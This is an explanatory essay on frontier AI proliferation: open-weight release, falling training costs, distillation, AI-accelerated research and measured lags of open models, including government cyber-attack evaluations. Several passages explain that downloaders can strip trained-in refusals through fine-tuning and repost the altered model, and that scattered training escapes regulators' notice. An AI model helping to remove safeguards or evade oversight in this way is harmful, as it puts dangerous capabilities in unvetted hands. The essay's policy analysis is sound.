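# When frontier AI is no longer confined to a few developers: open collaboration, unregulated fragmentation and the paths between

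## What could follow when a few developers lose their hold on frontier AI?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence that exists at a given time. For most of the 2020s only a few companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, could produce it, and everyone else had to use it through their services. Their hold is weakening. By 2026 anyone could download models that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, places only several months behind the best. If this continues, some people expect a shared enterprise, rather like open-source software, while others expect dangerous tools to be available to everyone with nobody in charge. A view in between is that powerful models can spread widely as long as the most dangerous abilities are withheld until tests and preparations are done.

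### Models, weights and degrees of openness

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A model can therefore leave the frontier without losing any of its abilities, because newer models have surpassed it. The harm someone can do with a model depends on its abilities, not on its rank.

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, stresses that this process is very resource-intensive. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the original training.

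Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse, block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives up all of those powers for good, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never undo the release.

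People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Most "open" releases leave out the data and much of the code, so users can run and change the model but cannot check what it learned from or reproduce it. An OECD.AI article, *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, sorts the parts that developers might publish into code, documentation and data (counting the weights as data), and treats openness as a spectrum. A developer can also publish weights but forbid certain uses in the licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such restrictions achieve much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

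Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train some into the model, by teaching it to refuse, and run others on their own servers, such as filters that screen requests. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. They can also remove the trained-in refusals through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Users sometimes weaken these refusals by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose.

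### Building a model, running one, changing one

Building a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people, money and know-how that companies keep to themselves. Compute has done the most to keep the field small. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, uses the term "Big Compute" for this situation, in which more compute generally yields a better model, so the companies that can gather the most chips build the best ones. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the largest training runs are likely to cost over a billion dollars by 2027, Nvidia holds 92% of the market for the processors used in this work, and Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips.

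The other barriers are weaker. Developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030, which would presumably favour companies that have private data or can generate substitutes. Know-how spreads as people change employers and publish papers. Rivals can also use distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

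Very little of this stands in the way of someone who only wants to use a finished model. Running one takes hardware in proportion to its size, and sizes vary enormously. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, were about 400 times larger than others. They also write that users can fine-tune open models with minimal cost and effort. Tse and colleagues, however, write that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise, so for now they think the danger from frontier-level open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. Both descriptions can be true, given the range of sizes. But Tse and colleagues also point out that only one group needs the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because it can then post the altered copy for everyone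 else to download.

Some actors can build a frontier-level system and others can only run one, so the two groups need to be counted separately. Publishing a model's weights quickly adds many operators but at first adds few builders. A world could have five builders and a hundred thousand operators, and rules that reach the five builders might still do some good there.

### Two questions, three outcomes

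The futures that people argue about differ in how many actors can build or run frontier-level systems and in whether shared rules, tests and institutions reach those actors.

**Open collaboration** is the outcome in which many developers share models, methods and safety work under common norms. Common tests and an agreed way to report flaws would count as norms if developers followed them, even without a law requiring it.

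**Unregulated fragmentation** can have just as many actors, and perhaps the very same ones. Here no shared rules reach them.

In the **middle path**, models spread widely, but the release of the most dangerous capabilities depends on tests, delays or preparation. Its rules apply mostly before release, because little can be controlled afterwards. Özcan and colleagues propose one version, a tiered system that grants openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Anyone running such a system would need to estimate the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They would also consider preparation time, the months in which defenders can act before a new capability becomes freely available.

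The two questions are partly linked. Kembery points out that Big Compute happened to suit regulators because there were few developers to watch, the compute used in a training run gave rough advance warning of the model's capabilities, and chips are physical objects that can be counted. If capable models become small, easy to alter and trainable on scattered hardware, which Kembery calls "Proliferation", all three advantages weaken. More actors make shared rules harder to apply, but not necessarily impossible.

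The baseline for all three outcomes is a future in which a few firms keep control. GO-Science expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, while capabilities behind the frontier become a commodity. This baseline has its own dangers, and the *Singapore Consensus* warns that closed models might concentrate large amounts of power. An argument against open release therefore has to show that things would go better with a few firms in control, not just that open release carries risk.

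### The same file in three worlds

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In one scenario, outside researchers examine the model with shared tests, maintainers of widely used programs run it on their own code, and when someone finds a fault in the model, most users install the corrected version. In another, nobody outside the company has tested the model. Someone removes the safeguards and reposts it, and banks learn what it can do at the same time as the criminals who target them. In a third, before release, the developer fine-tuned a copy for malicious purposes to see how much harm it could do, concluded that the model would add a lot to what attackers could already do, and delayed publication for some months while maintainers used it to patch their programs.

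The same model file could be available for download in all three cases, so openness alone does not determine which outcome we get.

As for actual releases, shared tests do not seem to reach most of them. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed a set of evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and then reviewed 37 model families from 2025 and early 2026. One family met all the practices. Most met none. (These are the authors' own standards, which they published after most of these models were out, so the result shows a gap in practice and not a broken promise.)

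One company's caution also does not bind another. The web edition of *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan and colleagues, gives an example from mid-2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had meanwhile updated its open-weight model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks and had minimal constraints. General benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons-related ability, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures. The example shows two companies making opposite decisions about comparable systems, with no common standard for judging which was right, but it does not prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

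### Two meanings of fragmentation

Writers on geopolitics use "fragmentation" differently, to mean the division of the world into national blocs, each with its own chips, models and regulations. GO-Science, for example, describes a "fragmented global system" with spheres of influence around the United States and China.

"Unregulated fragmentation" means the problem of many actors without common rules. The geopolitical problem is more clearly called "division into blocs", and either can occur without the other. In "Transformation Economy", one of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, two American companies serve nearly the whole market and international cooperation is near the bottom of the scale, so the world is divided into blocs even though frontier AI has hardly spread. Conversely, fraudsters, hobbyists and start-ups in a single country could all be running powerful models under no common rules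 while their government gets on well with every other. A bloc may also have very strict rules inside its own borders. Still, the two problems make each other worse, because model files cross borders easily and a rule that only one bloc enforces will miss copies everywhere else.

### The "Wild West" and its neighbours

GO-Science had already explored some of these possibilities in 2023, in scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. It later published them as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The team consulted over 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

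GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5. A 5 for access means many smaller developers and open-source projects supply the models, and a 1 means big technology companies control them.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Global cooperation | Who has the leading models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Open-source developers, with the big labs some weeks behind |
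| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Big labs, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | One big company, with rivals close behind |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Technology giants, through tightly controlled interfaces |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Big labs, with open-source developers gaining on them |

Of the five scenarios, "Wild West" is the closest to unregulated fragmentation. Its problems come mainly from the number and variety of suppliers, and less from open weights than one might expect. The mainstream companies have fairly effective safety systems, but this doesn't help much because criminals have plenty of other systems to choose from for fraud and voice cloning, and the authorities cannot keep up with the volume. The scenario also includes a lively market in new products, which the name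 doesn't suggest.

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" is the more alarming of the two open scenarios. Open-source developers get ahead of the big labs by combining several narrow systems into highly capable autonomous agents. The labs take a few weeks to catch up, which is long enough for serious attacks and accidents. By 2030, intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are using these tools to develop biological weapons. Academics also use them to find vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

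The scenarios also include the baseline. In "Knife's Edge", one company sells access to what it calls artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability at most cognitive tasks) and keeps the weights secret. Nobody can evaluate everything the system might do. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the technology works as its operators expect, and many people lose their jobs to it.

Both open scenarios score 1 or 2 for safety and all three controlled ones score 4 or 5, but this difference isn't really evidence against openness. GO-Science deliberately left out new British government action and any future that was largely benign, so a world of open models under working common rules had little chance of being included. The scores reflect what experts in 2023 found plausible together under those restrictions.

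GO-Science replaced its set of scenarios in June 2026. "Open Frontier" replaces "Wild West" and pays more attention to the opportunities. In it, the world is also largely split into American and Chinese spheres, so both kinds of fragmentation happen at once. In a new scenario, "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents push allied countries to adopt shared safety standards for the most capable systems, although compliance elsewhere is partial. Several American companies still build the leading systems in this scenario, so it is closer to a well-regulated baseline than to the middle path. Neither set has a counterpart to open collaboration.

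In both sets of scenarios, GO-Science also had to assume a way for the leaders to lose their hold. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a chip shortage pushes open-source developers towards methods that need less compute. In "Wild West", capabilities improve only moderately, and in "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028, which gives others time to catch up. Neither set includes a scenario in which the frontier keeps advancing rapidly on ever larger budgets while many developers keep pace.

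## Why does frontier-level AI become cheaper, and can the leaders stay ahead?

Each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, such as that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, falls, while the cost of training the best model anyone can build rises. More developers can therefore reach levels that only a few companies used to reach. But by the time they do, the best models have improved, and most developers cannot afford to match them. Whether the leaders keep their advantage depends on how these two trends combine and how much the remaining gap in ability matters.

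### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give two examples of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

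*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models that each ranked among the top ten for training compute when they were released. The hardware and energy cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 cost $40 million on this measure, and growth at the same rate from there would lead to the billion-dollar runs that GO-Science expects by 2027.

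A newcomer would need more than the $40 million, which counts only the value that the chips lost while OpenAI used them for the run. Buying those chips cost about $800 million. Renting would avoid that expense, but Cottier and colleagues' estimates are about twice as high when they use cloud rental prices. For the four models they studied most closely, researchers and engineers also accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost.

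Suppose that reaching a given level of AI capability costs $100 million today and that this cost falls threefold a year, while the frontier budget also starts at $100 million but grows 2.4-fold a year.

| Years from now | Cost of today's level | Budget of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $240 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $576 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $1.4 billion |

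A developer with $10 million could reach today's level in about two years, and one with $1 million in a little over four. If a company keeps spending $100 million on each new model, its money will buy 27 times as much after three years. But a leader that started with the same budget and kept raising it will buy about 370 times as much as it did at the start, which puts the company about 16 months behind.

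### What makes a given level cheaper

Better algorithms account for most of the fall. Researchers find network designs and training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) adopts a 2024 estimate that a given amount of compute becomes 2.8 times as effective each year for language models. The compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell at a similar pace, halving every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

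Chips improve more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. The two gains multiply, so they cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.9 a year, close to the rate implied by the ImageNet and GPT-3 examples. Assuming a threefold annual fall is therefore fairly cautious.

The 2.8 estimate may now be too cautious because it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability that seems to coincide with the arrival of those models in 2024. These measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Some of the acceleration presumably comes from more compute, but it would be surprising if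 none of it came from better methods.

Distillation instead trains a student model to copy the answers, and often the worked solutions, of a teacher model that someone else has already paid for. The teacher's developer had to find out by expensive trial and error which ways of solving a problem succeed, while the student is given only the successful ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made this way. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its reasoning model R1.

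The savings from distillation depend on how good the available teacher model is, so distillation has no yearly rate of savings of its own. It brings followers close behind the leaders, but a student model that only imitates its teacher will not normally overtake it. The leaders can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts, and some want governments to help.

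The remaining cause is further training of an existing base model. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A developer who downloads open weights can skip that stage and pay only for the later ones. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000, and the cost of the base model's final training run at about $5.6 million (neither figure includes earlier research and failed experiments). An outsider starting from the same base model would have avoided about 95% of the combined cost. The share is likely to be smaller where developers spend much more on the later stages, as many now do. As with distillation, the saving lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing good base models.

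Better algorithms and chips thus lower the cost of building a model from scratch, while distillation and open base models let a developer skip much of that work. The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. In the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues considered, the price of using a language model at a given level of performance fell at least ninefold a year.

### Efficiency helps the leaders too

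It is tempting to conclude that falling costs must erode the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues explain why this does not follow. They write the performance of a model, *p*, as a function of the money invested in compute, *i*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and represents chip quality, while *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and represents algorithm quality. As both improve, a given level of performance requires less investment each year, which is called the access effect. A given investment also yields higher performance each year, which is called the performance effect. Because the same improvements cause both effects, a discovery that lets a small company build last year's best model also lets a large company build a better one.

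Their example has three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a "secondary actor" with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with a given capability. The large investor can do so after one round of improvements, the secondary actor after another, and the individual eventually. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two lack. New abilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to reach the biggest spenders first and spread afterwards.

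Specialised tools are an exception, which matters for biology. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. Such tools might contribute to a biological weapon without anyone having to spend much on compute, in which case there is no particular reason to expect the largest investor to be first.

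The basic model assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true. Leaders have raised their budgets much faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Releasing model weights narrows it, because small actors can then download a model instead of waiting until they can afford to train one.

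A performance ceiling would also help followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, even the largest budget could buy almost no improvement, while developers with less money could still catch up. Pilz and colleagues think leaders gradually lose their advantage wherever such a ceiling exists, though a company can stay dominant for other reasons, such as customers finding it hard to switch. So the leaders' ability to stay ahead in general-purpose AI depends partly on whether it has anything like a ceiling.

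### The argument for convergence

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small "meek" models will approach the best ones in performance even if the leaders keep outspending everyone else, because each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before.

They measure models by their loss, which is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lower is better. A published scaling law relates the loss *L* to the number of operations used in training, *C*:

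*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks slowly as compute grows, with ten times the compute removing about 30% of it.

Now take two developers who each start with a $1,000 training run, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Both benefit equally from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold). The meek developer spends $1,000 every year. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, which is faster than the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, so the assumption favours the leader. The meek developer's effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After *t* years the gap in loss is:

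gap = 1070 × [(3.9^*t* × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

The gap starts at zero, peaks after about 3.3 years, and then narrows towards zero because the leader is already near the floor while the meek developer is still approaching it. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With an older scaling law, in which performance improves more slowly with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

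Whether the meek developer is catching up depends on what a gap in loss means in practice. After ten years the two losses differ by only 0.09, less than half the peak difference. But the meek developer has only reached the loss that the leader reached in year five, so it is nearly five years behind and falling further behind every year. Its loss is also about seven times as far from the floor as the leader's. The same equation therefore predicts convergence if one subtracts the two losses, and growing inequality if one compares the ratio of their distances from the floor or counts the years between them.

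Gundlach and colleagues give reasons for subtracting. They fitted a curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that the gap in scores would also open and then close. The leader's advantage lasts longer, however, when a task needs several correct answers in a row. This could matter a lot for AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 99.9% of the time might score almost the same on an exam, but the first would complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time and the second about 90%, a difference an employer would notice.

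The paper acknowledges another limit: its law describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from what succeeds, and from training on text that models generate. Nobody has shown that abilities acquired this way approach the same floor, or any floor. AI systems have proved several famous open conjectures in 2026, which is hard to describe as approaching the limit of predicting human writing. Even a small advantage may also decide who wins a contest, such as one between a hacker and a defender.

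Their own data support convergence for people who run models, but leave it open for people who build them. Using a public leaderboard from May 2025, they compared the best model overall with the best one costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, and found that the cheaper models had caught up remarkably well. To compare models by training budget, they had to use model size as a rough substitute. The gap there seemed to be constant or growing, but they call that result inconclusive.

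### If AI does the research

The strongest objection to convergence is that the leaders may be able to use their best models to discover better algorithms. Their lead in capability would then give them a lead in research, which would further increase their lead in capability. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote in 2023, and by late 2026 there was evidence about it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed account. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as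 Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. This might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

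Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Comparing open-weight models with the best public ones can therefore understate how far ahead the leaders are.

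Google's experience looks different. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work, with people still involved. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors.

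The two statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if AI helps a great deal with individual jobs while something else limits the whole process. They also come from different months. Google's report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. If it and METR are both right, the leaders are not all speeding up together, and only one or two companies may be extending their lead.

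METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result is evidence of faster progress and only indirectly of a wider lead. Followers have AI assistants too. If they gain the same speed-up, the lag in months gets shorter. If only the leader gains it, the lead grows, and measuring it in months understates the growth. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader's pace doubles while the follower's stays the same. After a year the lag is only nine months, but at the leader's new pace those nine months equal a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

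There is some reason to think followers will gain less. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much help researchers would need to double the overall pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithmic progress would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, results grow with the square root of each, so getting two to three times the results takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

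In the same simple model, the speed of discovery also scales with the square root of experimental compute. A developer with equally good AI assistants but a hundredth of the experimental compute would make discoveries at a tenth of the speed, so cheap AI researchers would not make up for a shortage of chips to run their experiments on.

The equation from *Meek Models* can show whether this defeats the argument for convergence. Changing one number at a time gives the two variants on the right, which Gundlach and colleagues did not try.

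| Years from the start | Gap in the original model | Leader's algorithms improve at twice the pace | Follower gets no new algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

A faster leader makes surprisingly little difference after ten years. It can never get below the floor, so the gap cannot exceed the follower's own distance from it. The result changes completely if new algorithms stop reaching the follower, who then has only better chips to rely on. On this model, secrecy protects a lead much better than speed does. (Anyone who doubts that there is a floor will of course worry about speed as well.)

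The leaders seem to understand this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Complete secrecy is unlikely to last, because researchers change jobs, rivals make the same discoveries independently, and distillation lets them copy some of a method's results without learning the method. A follower who gets new algorithms a year late remains on the converging path, but a year further back. The lead lasts longest if AI produces discoveries faster than they leak.

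### Training on scattered computers

Followers who lack a large data centre might try to pool smaller ones, but slow communication between them would hold up training. In ordinary training, many chips each process part of the data and must combine their results after every step, and a long run has many thousands of steps. For a model with ten billion weights, each exchange could involve about 20 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second would take more than two and a half minutes to carry that, while the chips could finish the step itself in seconds. Large developers avoid this delay by paying for fast links between machines, which Cottier and colleagues estimate make up about 17% of the hardware and energy cost.

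One solution is to communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data, though the models tested were far smaller than frontier models. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, across three continents on a trillion tokens.

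By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), that run used about 6 × 10²² operations. GPT-4, which was already more than a year old, had used more than 10²⁵, at least 160 times as many. The machines were also professional servers in data centres rather than home computers, because this method requires each site to hold and update a whole copy of the model.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better. Much of the work is running a model on problems, which separate machines can do with little communication. They send back only the model's attempts and occasionally receive updated weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way in 2025. It started from an existing open-weight model, so the expensive first stage of training was already done.

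But better communication does not reduce the number of operations a training run needs. A run that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing still needs that much when the chips are spread across fifty sites, and probably a little more, because slow links and unreliable machines waste some of it. The leaders can also use the same methods to join up their own data centres. For now, training across scattered computers lets groups with moderate resources build or improve models that are well behind the frontier. It also makes their work harder for governments to detect, because no single site has to be large enough to attract attention.

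## How far behind the leaders are the models anyone can download?

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On one general index, it was about three months behind the closed models. Other measurements from the same year put open models four, seven or ten months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from what people test and how they calculate the gap.

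### Calculating a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, the lag is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

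By 3 December the lag for the same pair had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag drops whenever a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Lags measured on release days are therefore low points, and the average over a whole period will be higher.

Both figures are calculated by starting from an open model and looking back to when closed models reached the same score. The lag can also be measured forward, as the time an open model will take to match the best closed one. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. No open model has reached that score, so this lag is not yet known. Anyone who wants to treat the lag as preparation time needs the forward figure. But estimating it from closed models that have already been matched gives too short an answer, because those that take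 longest to match are the most likely to be still unmatched. Measuring backward avoids this bias, but it compares open models with the closed models of several months ago.

### Epoch's general index

Epoch AI has measured the lag twice with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of about three months since January 2023. The detailed calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely within that period. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model at the time.

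For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model of the time was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

The word "significantly" makes a large difference. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can pass that test even if it is probably somewhat worse. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months. The gap in scores, which averaged 8 points, also seems like more than four months of progress. It is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

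### Public and private questions

Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them or on close imitations. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight at least partly private, suggests how much this matters. For each benchmark, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score (usually at steps of five percentage points) to when an open model did. Across about 110 such gaps, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

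The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found something similar in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting a tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two benchmarks test different things, so earlier exposure to the public questions can't explain all of the wider gap on PortBench. Still, Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

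Private benchmarks may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the developer's own service and rent the open model from another host, which may run it slightly less well. OpenAI also had some access to the private mathematics problems in FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models pass the benchmark's thresholds early.

### The same model on different tests

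GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how far the answers can spread for one model on one date.

| Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall capability score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
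| AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The 3.4 months come from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, who used almost the same method as Raschka.

The spread is even wider when the starting point is a closed model. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it 130 days later on the index that Raschka uses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, used other benchmarks and found that the gap closed only with DeepSeek's updated R1, after eight and a half months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had caught up with o1 after eleven months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

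### Cyber tasks

Governments have made a particular effort to measure how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two types of task. The 70 "narrow" tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. They range in difficulty from technical novice to expert, and a model gets five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

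The other type is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been a leader in cyber tasks even when new. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because, when a model stalls, it is hard to tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The ranges also lack the defenders and alarms that real networks would have.

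The open models were much cheaper to run. At listed prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts at a range with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help where success is partly luck, but probably not where the model gets stuck at the same step every time. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro 28 cents.

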